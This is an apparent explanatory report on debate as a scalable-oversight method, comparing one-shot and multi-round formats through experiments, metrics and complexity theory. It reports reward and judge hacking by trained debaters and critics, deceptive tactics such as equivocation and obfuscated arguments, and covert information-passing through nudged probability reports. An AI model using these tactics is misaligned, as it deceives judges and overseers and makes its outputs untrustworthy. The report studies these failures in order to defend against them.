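# One-Shot Independent Arguments or Debate in Rounds: Which Gives More Reliable Judgements?

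## What exactly is being compared?

In AI safety research, debate is a method for answering a question that the judge cannot settle alone. Two AI models argue before the judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge decides which to believe. The models can each write one argument without seeing the other's. They can also answer each other over several rounds, which takes more computation and gives each side a chance to expose the other's mistakes or to talk the judge out of a correct view. Researchers have tried both arrangements and many in between.

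The method responds to a problem in how developers train language models. They do so partly with ratings. A person or another model scores an answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This works as long as the rater can tell good answers from bad ones. A rater who lacks the expertise to check a graduate-level physics solution, or the time to check a literature review, will reward whatever looks right. Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, asked in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* (2024), "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?" Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight.

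*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed to solve it with a game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and the agents learn by playing it repeatedly against each other, much as Go programs improve by playing themselves. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy and training should find it. The theoretical support is an analogy with complexity theory, in which longer exchanges let a limited judge settle harder problems. The debate is needed only for training, and once the model is in use it can answer questions without one.

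In the original game, the agents choose what to argue for and may choose the same answer. Most of the early experiments assign the sides instead, so one debater always has to defend a false answer. In some work called "multi-agent debate", several models discuss a question and then vote, with no judge.

### One question, five formats

The formats are easiest to tell apart with a single example. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, print part of a debate about a short story. The question is why the family in the story is travelling together, and the two possible answers are that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets or that they see an opportunity to make money. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the question, the two answers and whatever the debaters write. Debaters may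 quote the story, and the transcript shows the judge which quotations are genuine.

Consultancy is the baseline. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). One model, the consultant, argues for an answer chosen by coin flip. Suppose it is assigned the missionaries. It quotes Reba, a member of the family, on building up a community and having all the babies they want, and the judge has to decide without hearing an opposing argument. In the original version, the judge could question the consultant. Arnesen and colleagues dropped the questions, gave the consultant a second speech, and told the judge that the answer is probably wrong if a consultant with the truth on its side would have had better arguments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy has the same structure as the ordinary situation in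 which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. In a variant called open consultancy, the model picks its own answer.

Double consultancy adds a second consultant for the other answer. This one quotes Grampa, who boasts of having made a hundred million dollars that his relatives are waiting to inherit. Neither consultant reads the other's speeches, but the judge reads all of them together. Arnesen and colleagues also tried a weaker version, ensembled consultancy, in which the judge scores each consultancy separately, without seeing the two cases together, and the experimenters average the scores.

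The only thing hidden from each consultant is the other's speech. The prompts in Arnesen and colleagues' appendix name both answers and tell each consultant to criticise the opposing one. So the missionary consultant can attack the money theory in advance, but it can't explain away Grampa's boast, because it can't see that the other consultant has cited it.

In a one-shot debate, each side writes a single speech at the same time as the other. Arnesen and colleagues note that, at evaluation, this is identical to a double consultancy with one speech per side. The two differ only in training, where debaters practise against an opponent and consultants practise alone. Both formats count as one-shot independent arguments.

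A two-round simultaneous debate opens in the same way, but each side then reads both opening speeches and writes a second, so the judge gets four speeches. The missionary debater can now reply that Grampa was airing a personal grievance and not stating the family's purpose, and the money debater can reply that Reba was talking about having children and not about colonising anything. Speeches that answer an argument the other side has already made are called rebuttals. In a sequential debate, the second speaker in each round reads the first speaker's speech before writing, so rebuttal can start in round one.

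Proposer-critic debate drops the two fixed answers. One model, the proposer, writes its own answer and defends it. A critic comments on the answer, and the judge decides whether it is right. On the family question, a proposer might say "missionaries" and cite Reba, and a critic would then search the story for evidence against that answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) calls the proposer Alice, the critic Bob and the format AB. In its ABA format, Alice also gets to reply. Bob's reward is the share of the judge's votes that Alice doesn't win, which gives him a reason to attack even a correct answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win.

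| Format | What a side has read of the other's case | What the judge reads | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | There is no other side | One side's speeches | The consultant |
| Double consultancy | Nothing | Both sides' speeches | Nobody |
| One-shot debate | Nothing | Two speeches | Nobody |
| Two-round simultaneous debate | Nothing at first, then the opening speech | Four speeches | Nobody |
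| Proposer-critic, no reply (AB) | The critic has read the answer | Answer and critique | The critic |
| Proposer-critic with reply (ABA) | The critic has read the answer, the proposer the critique | Answer, critique and reply | The proposer |

### Four choices in one

The choice between one-shot and multi-round formats involves four separate variables: whether each side sees the other's case, how many speeches there are, who speaks last, and how much text the judge has to read. Most comparisons change several of these at once.

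In a two-round simultaneous debate, unlike a one-shot debate, the debaters see each other's openings. There are also twice as many speeches, and so more quotations from the story. If the judge does better, the cause may be the rebuttals or the extra quotations. Double consultancy with two speeches per side helps to separate these explanations. It gives the judge as many speeches as a two-round debate, and the main difference is that the consultants don't see each other's speeches. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of rebuttal, but it isn't a perfect control because Arnesen and colleagues trained their consultants separately from their debaters.

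The comparison needs a separate control for length. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, the experimenters let a proposer with no critic think for as many tokens as the longest debate transcript contained. If the lone proposer does as well as the debate, the exchange added nothing except computation.

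Model judges are easily swayed by who speaks last. Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind told Quanta Magazine that inconsequential features such as "which debater had the last word" can affect how models behave. In a sequential debate, adding one speech gives the last word to the other side, so AB and ABA differ in who finishes as well as in length. Adding two speeches leaves the last word with the same side. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran two-turn and four-turn versions of proposer-critic debate, and the critic spoke last in both. To address the problem, Irving and colleagues had earlier suggested simultaneous statements, playing each question twice with the order swapped, or a points handicap like the one Go gives the second player.

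A longer transcript takes more work to produce and read, and it gives a debater more room to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In early runs without a word limit, the critic in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers then capped critiques at between 50 and 150 words.

A single critique of a visible answer falls between independent arguments and debate in rounds. The critic has read the answer, so it can identify the exact line that fails, which it could not do if it argued blind. But the proposer has not replied, so nobody has tested the objection. Elasky and colleagues call this case "openings-only debate", where the judge sees only the answer and the critic's opening stance. Some confusion about extra rounds comes from how people classify this case. Evidence that one critique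 is enough counts against long debates, but it does not show that the two sides can do without seeing each other's work.

### Measuring a reliable judgement

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the known right answer. Arnesen and colleagues ask the judge for a probability and count the verdict as right if the correct answer gets more than 50%. Guessing between two answers scores 50%. Another baseline is direct answering, in which the judge answers the question alone. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argue in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate can therefore produce higher accuracy than consultancy without improving on direct answering.

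Proposer accuracy is the share of a proposer's answers that are right, regardless of how the judge assesses them. Wells and colleagues treat it as the main measure of success in training because, in use, the model will mostly give its answer with no debate afterwards, a reason already present in the 2018 proposal. Proposer accuracy can be low even when the judge assesses every answer correctly, and it can improve even when the judge keeps making mistakes.

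When a judge labels answers as correct or incorrect, plain accuracy can also fail to show whether the judge can tell the two apart. Suppose 80 of 100 proposed answers are right. A judge that accepts every answer scores 80%, although its verdicts carry no information. A judge that rejects 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 15 of the 80 right ones also scores 80%.

| | Accepts everything | Catches 15 of 20 errors, rejects 15 of 80 right answers |
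|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0 | 0.49 |

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the judge's F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, which is how often the verdict is right when the judge gives it, and recall, which is the share of cases deserving the verdict that receive it. A judge who never says "incorrect" scores zero for that verdict. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1 because the format affects which verdict the judge leans towards, and accuracy can hide which verdict the errors favour. For example, a one-sided consultancy tends to make the judge agree with the proposer.

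Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which works from the four possible outcomes. Suppose the judge accepts $a$ right answers and $b$ wrong ones, and rejects $c$ right answers and $d$ wrong ones. Then

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. It is also set to 0 by convention for a judge who accepts everything, because the formula then gives zero over zero. It falls whether the judge becomes too trusting or too harsh, so it suits a study of debaters who might push the judge in either direction.

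This matters a great deal for proposer-critic debate, where the share of right answers depends on the proposer and changes as the proposer learns. It matters little for assigned-side experiments, where the consultant is wrong exactly half the time, so a judge who always agrees gets 50%.

### What the judge can see, and what the verdict is for

The family question is an example of a hidden-information setting, in which the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues suggested this design because in 2018 no system was better than people at most of the tasks of interest, so experimenters could give the debaters more information than the judge as a substitute for better thinking. Their own trial used images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, and the judge saw only the four or six pixels they chose to reveal. Reading-comprehension experiments use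 the same design with stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words, the range Michael gives in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

In a visible-information setting, the judge can see the whole problem, such as a piece of code, and lacks only the ability to check it well. This is closer to the situation debate is meant for, and it changes the debater's job. A debater can help a judge who can't see the story just by supplying the right quotation, but when the judge can already see everything, the debater has to help the judge reason. Elasky and colleagues observe that debate's advantage in earlier experiments shrank once the judge could read the passage, and they take this as a sign that some of the gain came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. A result from one setting is therefore weak evidence about the other.

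Experiments also differ in how they use the verdict. In the simpler kind, the experimenters run each debate once and compare the verdict with the truth. In training, the verdict becomes a reward. The debaters are adjusted slightly towards whatever won, then debate again before the same judge, and this repeats for many steps. They can then learn to win by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right, which is called judge hacking. In a post on the 2026 study, Google DeepMind describes training a single model on a judge's rewards with no critic. The reward kept rising, while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. Critics can also learn to hack a judge. Wells and colleagues found that one learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language, until the weaker of their two judges was rejecting far more of the correct proposals.

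Training runs are expensive, so some researchers use best-of-N as a stand-in. They draw N candidate answers or speeches from a model and keep the one that the judge scores highest, which puts pressure on the judge without changing the model. But as Wells and colleagues explain, sampling only finds behaviour that the model already shows occasionally, whereas training can lead in small steps to tricks that the original model would almost never have tried. A format that gives good labels with untrained debaters may therefore fail once the debaters have learned the judge's habits. Rebuttals that seem to add nothing in a single labelling pass may also still discourage a critic from making dishonest arguments over a long training run. Elasky and colleagues tested rebuttals only for labelling, and explicitly left open their value in training.

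## What can a second round do that a first cannot?

A debater who writes without seeing the opponent's argument may know which answer to attack, but not which reasons the opponent will give for it. An opponent could give any number of false reasons for a wrong answer, and a single speech can rebut only a few of them in advance. In a second round, the debater has to deal only with the reasons the opponent actually gave.

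Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali is warmer, so a judge who stopped here would probably choose it. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Each reply changes which place the judge would choose. In a one-shot exchange, Alice would have had to foresee that Bob would suggest Bali, and Bob would have had to foresee the passport problem along with every other objection to Bali, real or invented.

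The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument and ignores the beaches, the February temperatures and everything else that might matter. This works only if the debaters can't switch to a new answer. If Alice had replied to "Bali" with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she should lose, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. The rule matters because replies also help liars, who can change their story to fit what the other side has revealed. In the handwritten-digit game that Irving and colleagues tried, with four pixels revealed, the honest player won 85.2% of games when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 59.7% when the liar didn't have to.

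### What each extra message adds

Irving and colleagues make the case for rounds mathematically. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, so each side always finds its best message. They then ask which problems the judge can decide correctly after a given number of messages, where two messages make up one sequential round.

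A judge who receives no messages can decide the problems in the class P, which are those that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve.

One message from Alice extends this to NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" has a proof that the judge can check quickly, even if it is hard to find. One such problem is whether a university can fit its exams into ten slots without clashes. Finding a timetable may take an enormous search, but once Alice presents one, the judge only has to check it for clashes.

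Two messages, one from Alice and then one from Bob, give the class Σ2P, the second level of what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy. These are questions of the form "is there an x that no y can defeat?" Suppose the question is whether some smaller circuit does the same job as a given chip. Alice can present a smaller circuit, but the judge can't test it on every input. Bob can search for an input on which the two circuits differ, and the judge needs to try only that one. In symbols, with $H$ for the judge's yes-or-no verdict on question $q$, the answer is "yes" when

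$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1.$$

Each further message adds another "there is" or "for all" and moves the debate up one level of the hierarchy. If the number of messages can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a turn limit, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps, provided that its state at any moment can be described reasonably briefly. Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal debate gives the right answer.

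### Where one-shot arguments fit

The 2018 scheme has no row for two speeches written independently, but complexity theorists had already studied that game. *Symmetric Alternation Captures BPP* (Russell and Sundaram, 1995) introduced the class S2P, which Ran Canetti defined independently at about the same time. One side argues for "yes" and the other for "no". Each submits one speech without seeing the other's, and a polynomial-time judge reads both. A problem belongs to S2P if the correct side always has a speech that beats every speech the other side could write.

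Fortnow (2025), in *Search versus Decision for S2P*, describes this as a huge grid. Each row is a possible speech for "yes", each column is a possible speech for "no", and each cell holds 1 if the judge would rule "yes" on that pair and 0 otherwise. When the true answer is "yes", some row contains only ones. When it is "no", some column contains only zeros. If the "no" side may read the other speech first, it needs only one zero in the row its opponent chose, and that zero can be in a different column for each row. Reading the opponent's speech adds nothing else in the mathematical model, but this matters a lot in the chip example. Without seeing Alice's circuit, Bob would need one short list of test inputs that catches every faulty circuit she might present, and there is no guarantee that such a list exists.

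Even when neither side sees the other's argument, competition can settle some questions that a single argument can't. Suppose the question is whether the shortest route through fifty towns is an even number of kilometres long. A judge given only one route can't tell whether a shorter one exists. If both sides submit a route, the judge takes the shorter and checks whether its length is even. The honest side submits the shortest possible route, so the other side can't beat it. Rebuttals would add nothing here, because the judge can compare the two routes directly.

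Cai (2001), in *S2P ⊆ ZPP^NP*, put an upper limit on what blind speeches can achieve. ZPP^NP is the class of problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can solve without ever giving a wrong answer, if it can consult an "oracle" that instantly answers any NP question. Cai's algorithm keeps a list of "yes" speeches and uses the oracle to check whether any "no" speech beats them all. If none does, the answer is "yes", because if the answer were "no", some "no" speech would beat every "yes" speech. If many do, the algorithm samples some of them and looks for a "yes" speech that beats the whole sample. If there isn't one, the answer is "no". Otherwise the algorithm adds the new speech to its list, which very probably eliminates at least half of the remaining "no" speeches. After polynomially many repetitions, few enough remain to check one at a time.

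This procedure can establish that "yes" is right without finding the speech that wins for "yes". Fortnow showed that finding the winning speech is probably much harder than deciding who should win. So in a debate, an honest side may know the right answer and still be unable to write the one speech that would prove it against any opponent.

| Exchange | What the side with the truth needs | Class |
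|---|---|---|
| No messages | Nothing, since the judge works alone | P |
| One message from Alice | A proof the judge can check | NP |
| One speech each, written blind | A speech that beats every possible opposing speech | S2P |
| Alice speaks, then Bob replies | For Alice, a speech that survives every reply; for Bob, a reply to the speech she gave | Σ2P |
| Polynomially many messages | A good reply at every turn | PSPACE |

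S2P contains NP and lies inside Σ2P, which lies inside PSPACE. But nobody has proved that any of these classes is larger than the one before it, or even that PSPACE is larger than P. If P and PSPACE are equal, the judge could answer everything alone and debate would add nothing in this model. Under the weaker assumption that polynomial-size circuits can solve SAT, the standard NP problem of whether a logical formula can be made true, the whole polynomial hierarchy collapses to S2P, an observation Cai credits to Samik Sengupta. One blind speech from each side would then settle everything that any fixed number of messages can. Most theorists expect the classes to differ, so the mathematical advantage of rounds is a well-supported conjecture.

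### A long calculation and a short game

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on a program and its input, and the program runs for $2^{20}$ (about a million) steps. Alice says the result is 7 and Bob says it isn't. The judge can carry out one step by hand but not a million.

Alice states what the program's memory contains at step 524,288, the halfway point. If Bob disagrees, the dispute moves to the first half, and if he agrees, it moves to the second. Alice then states the memory at the midpoint of the disputed half, and they repeat this until the disputed stretch is one step long, which takes about 20 exchanges. The two sides now agree on the memory before that step but not after it, so the judge performs the step and sees who is right. If Alice's result is wrong, at least one half of every disputed stretch contains an error, and an honest Bob can always point to it. If her result is right and she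 answers honestly, Bob can only lead the judge to a correct step.

The judge could find the same disputed step without rounds. Each side would write out all million states without seeing the other's list, and the judge would compare the two lists at the middle. If they match there, the judge looks in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Repeating this finds the step in about 20 comparisons. Here, 20 short exchanges only replace two documents of a million lines each. Rounds become essential only when the documents would be too long for anyone to write. A calculation of $2^{200}$ steps would need only 200 exchanges, but a full list of its states would have about $10^{60}$ entries.

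A chess problem is hard for a different reason, which is the number of replies a proof has to cover. "White can force a win in three moves" means that White has a first move such that, whatever Black replies, White has a second move such that, whatever Black replies, White has a third move that gives checkmate. One sequence ending in checkmate shows only that White wins against that particular defence, which may be a blunder. If Black has 30 legal replies each time, a full one-shot proof has to cover 30 × 30 = 900 lines of play. For a win in twenty moves, the number is about $10^{28}$, although each line is still short enough to read in a minute.

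The three-move problem takes five moves in all when played out in turns, and the twenty-move problem takes 39. Black chooses each defence after seeing White's move, so if any defence works, a perfect Black will find it. The judge only needs to know the rules and what checkmate looks like. The resulting single line of play is good evidence because Black was trying to avoid checkmate. If Black were weak, the line would be little better evidence than one White had written alone.

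Most real disputes probably share features with both the calculation and the chess problem. A disagreement over a long derivation resembles the calculation, and full working from each side might settle it. A claim that a plan is safe resembles the chess problem, since the plan has to survive every objection and nobody can list them all in advance.

### How much does the judge have to read?

More rounds mean a longer transcript, but the judge may not need to read most of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, across the input and the transcript, to reach the right verdict under optimal play.

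Their main construction is simple. Any computation can be written as a circuit of small logic gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her working or points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the output Alice claimed for that gate, and its two inputs. For a circuit with $s$ gates, this takes at most

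$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. With about a million gates, it comes to 23.

The same method works on debates themselves. Alice and Bob first hold a debate of any polynomial length. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, the calculation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a single alleged error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is that the problems debate can settle with a polynomial-time judge are exactly those it can settle when the judge reads only $O(\log n)$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the input. These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint for each input length. The judge can't read far fewer bits, because a question that depends on every bit of its input requires reading at least $\log_2 n$ of them.

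In their conclusion they say the judge needs around 20 queries for a million-bit input, regardless of how hard the problem is, but that figure is the minimum. The upper bound depends on the size of the judge's circuit, and a judge that needs $n^3$ gates for a million-bit input would read about 63 bits. Both numbers are tiny compared with the transcript, but the judge can read so little only because Bob has read Alice's working.

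### Honest debaters with limited time

In the $2^{200}$-step example, the honest debater has to know the state of the program halfway through, which no real model could compute. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) therefore requires that the honest side be able to win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If solving the problem takes $T$ steps, the honest debater needs on the order of $T \log T$, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however large $T$ becomes. The debate is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

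Their example is a model that drafts a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and nobody can afford to have an expert read every draft. One debater writes out all the reasoning, the other points to one step, and a person judges only that step. The protocol covers fewer problems than the 2018 theorem because it requires that a person with enough patience could, in principle, check the full reasoning. On harder problems, a dishonest debater may produce an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw the honest debater can't find in a reasonable time.

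A fixed number of human judgements can still be very large. If people's judgements vary, the first debater states what share of people would agree at each step, and after an objection the judge samples human opinions to test that share. With the constants printed in the 2024 paper, this takes roughly 20 million samples, even when the final answer is no more sensitive than any single judgement. The theorem shows that the number of samples doesn't grow with the length of the task, but not that collecting so many is feasible.

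Multiple rounds can help even without an opponent. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a judge who tosses coins and questions a single untrusted prover over many rounds can verify anything in PSPACE. In this report's terms, that is consultancy with a very good interrogator. AI safety researchers still wanted a second prover because, as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate*, the theorem fails when the calculation consults a black box such as human opinion, whose inner workings nobody can write down, while the debate theorem still holds. Chen and colleagues recover single-prover protocols for some of these cases, including calculations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. The judge can then spot-check a few judgements instead of relying on an opponent to find a wrong one.

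A newer protocol uses similar robustness to reduce the work needed to reply. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice repeatedly splits a claim into smaller claims and Bob chooses one to dispute, until a person can judge what is left. Suppose a claim counts as true if most papers in a field are sound and support it, and Alice says two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. That is at least a quarter of the papers on her list, so Bob has at least that chance of catching her by picking one at random. If she says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one bad paper would be enough to overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses.

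Rounds can also let a debater pass on information unrelated to the question, and checking that the verdict is correct won't detect this. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) studied the version of doubly-efficient debate in which a debater reports a probability at each step. The judge tolerates small errors, so the debater can encode information by nudging each report up or down and still win honestly. Each nudge discloses very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for persistent bias over several rounds at a time, which limits the problem but takes the judge more work.

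### When there is time for only two arguments

There are reasons to prefer a reply besides computing power. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked how to design a debate for a listener with little time. Five facts bear on a decision, and each supports either side 1 or side 2. The listener wants to choose the side that most of the facts support, but knows none of them. Both debaters know all five. They can cite only facts that support their own side, and they can't lie. The listener can hear two facts in total and decides by a rule fixed in advance.

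The five facts can turn out in 32 ways. For each format, Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rule that leads to the fewest wrong decisions.

| Format | Fewest mistakes over the 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One debater cites two facts | 4 |
| Each debater cites one fact, simultaneously | 5 |
| One debater cites a fact, then the other replies with one | 3 |

The simultaneous format does worse than even a single speaker. The best one-speaker rule requires two facts from the group {1, 2, 3} or two from the group {4, 5}. A speaker with three facts in favour always has such a pair, so mistakes occur only when a speaker has one such pair and no other facts in favour. The best simultaneous rule effectively decides ten of the cases by coin toss, which counts as five mistakes.

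The best sequential rule looks arbitrary.

| First speaker cites | Second speaker wins only by citing |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

A reply also conveys information through what the second speaker doesn't cite. If the first speaker cites fact 1 and the second answers with anything except fact 2, the listener can infer that fact 2 supports the first speaker. Two speeches each written without seeing the other can't convey this, because neither speaker knows what to answer.

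Real listeners may draw similar inferences. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine a debate about whether education was improving in the world's capitals. An opponent had cited Bangkok, where it had got worse, and the students could reply with Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half chose Manila, although nothing in the question made it better evidence than the others. Choosing a more distant city might have suggested that Manila did not support their case.

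The advantage is small, though, and it depends on the rule. A sequential debate with an easily stated rule can do worse than no debate at all. Suppose the listener requires debaters to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and a city from elsewhere with another from elsewhere. This is the best sequential rule that uses only those two categories, and it leads to seven mistakes. Requiring a single speaker to cite two cities from the same category leads to only four.

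A different change removes every mistake. The first debater may claim any three facts, truthfully or not, and the second wins only by showing that one of the three is false. A first debater with fewer than three good facts has to lie about at least one, and the second can expose that lie, so the listener checks only one fact. This would fail if the second debater had to write without seeing the first debater's claims, because a second debater with three good facts would have to guess which of them the opponent was going to lie about.

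### What the theorems assume

All of these results depend on how well the debaters play. In the 2018 theorem, both sides find the best message at every turn. Real models won't, and Irving and colleagues acknowledge that what matters is how debaters behave when their play is nearly perfect. They hope that such debaters will sometimes miss arguments without trying to mislead, but call this "far from a solid argument". Chen and colleagues add that the two models must have the same abilities and that one of them must be telling the truth; more rounds won't expose an error that both models defend.

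The judge has only a small task but must get it right. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow down to whether one line follows from three others, all full of terms the judge has never seen. A judge who knows basic mathematics but nothing about the specialised field could still rule correctly, though they expect the example to leave readers uneasy. They also worry about a judge who already believes the false answer and rejects a premise that both debaters accept. The theorems assume that a judge will act on a good rebuttal, but only experiments can show whether real judges do.

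*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* assumes, more realistically, that the person may carry out a check incorrectly, and its guarantees depend on how often this happens in each round. If a protocol needs a human check in every round and each check has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 rounds is about 18%. The halving protocol avoids this growing risk because the judge rules only once, at the end. But if the judge gets that ruling wrong, the liar wins, even when the honest debater has made no mistakes in all 20 exchanges.

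## Can a long debate hide a flaw?

The halving protocol works because an honest Bob can always tell which half of the calculation contains the error. This is not guaranteed in most real disputes. An expert may be sure that a conclusion is wrong but unable to find the faulty step in the argument for it. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 and 2020, when they tested debate with people as both debaters and judges.

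*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the team's early debates, which used questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. But free-text debates didn't work reliably even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

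### What the dishonest debaters did

The simplest tactic was to avoid the question. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the result would still hold if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to know what this meant and asked a new question instead. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections a debater had answered.

Some dishonest debaters broke the problem down in a misleading way and then said only true things within that framework. This worked best when the honest debater had to spend the debate attacking the framework instead of presenting a case. The team therefore had both sides write a constructive argument at the same time before either could attack. It also made each round narrower than the last. Each side made two to four short claims and objected to the other's, and one disputed objection became the topic of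 the next round. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and smallest dispute.

Narrowing the topic made ambiguous language a problem. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't show that any water spills. If it means the ice and the trapped air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on which half of the argument was under attack. With only 250 characters for an objection, the honest debater could rarely make the switch clear to a judge new to the subject.

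The team's remedy was cross-examination. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when it made the disputed statement, so the copy can't know how the debate has gone since. Here the question would be whether "the iceberg" includes the air. From either answer, the honest debater can tell which half of the argument to attack. If the copy answers differently when asked again, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. In debates between people, a teammate who had read only up to the disputed statement could answer instead.

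Extra rounds give a dishonest debater time to find out which meaning of an ambiguous claim will be useful. Cross-examination removes this advantage by holding the debater to an argument fixed at the start, much as a one-shot speech would. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination also extends the problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long.

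By the end of 2020, the rules covered several other tactics.

| Tactic | Rule change |
|---|---|
| Avoid questions and steer attention elsewhere | Each round narrows to one disputed claim |
| Make true claims that mislead when taken together | Debaters can also dispute which answer the claims support |
| Change the meaning of an ambiguous phrase | Cross-examination of an earlier copy |
| Return to the same question indefinitely | Choosing the next topic costs a debater part of the score |
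| Claim 99.99% confidence where 98% is right, and win 98% of the time | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, and train for points instead of wins |

The team developed these rules mostly by internal trial and error and gave up statistical comparisons against a baseline early on. Its work is good evidence that these tactics exist, but not of how often they succeed or how much each rule helps.

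### A chain of 100 steps

None of the rule changes solved a problem that Barnes ran into while playing both sides of a question about whether one of two pipes would squirt water farther. Without friction, the two had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. The honest side was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

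A long debate can hide a flaw through what *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls an obfuscated argument. Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false answer with a chain of 100 plausible steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. An honest debater who has to name the wrong step can only guess, and will be right 1 time in 100. The other 99 times, the judge correctly finds no flaw in the named step, and the false answer wins. Repeatedly halving the chain doesn't help either, because the honest debater has to guess correctly which half contains the flaw about seven times in a row.

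The honest debater could admit they don't know where the flaw is and say that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound proof with 100 steps. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument with no visible mistake, which one debater trusts and the other doubts.

Building such a chain takes no special knowledge. Let F be the false answer, and pick some statement A that is about as likely to be true as false. Claim "A" and "if A, then F". In logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and finding out which means finding out whether A is true. The debater can then defend "A" with another uncertain statement, B, using these two claims:

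$$B \Rightarrow A, \qquad (B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A.$$

If A is true, both are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, depending on B. Splitting "if A, then F" in the same way with a third statement gives four claims, one of them false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After seven rounds of splitting there are 128 claims, and the dishonest debater knows no more than the honest one about which is false.

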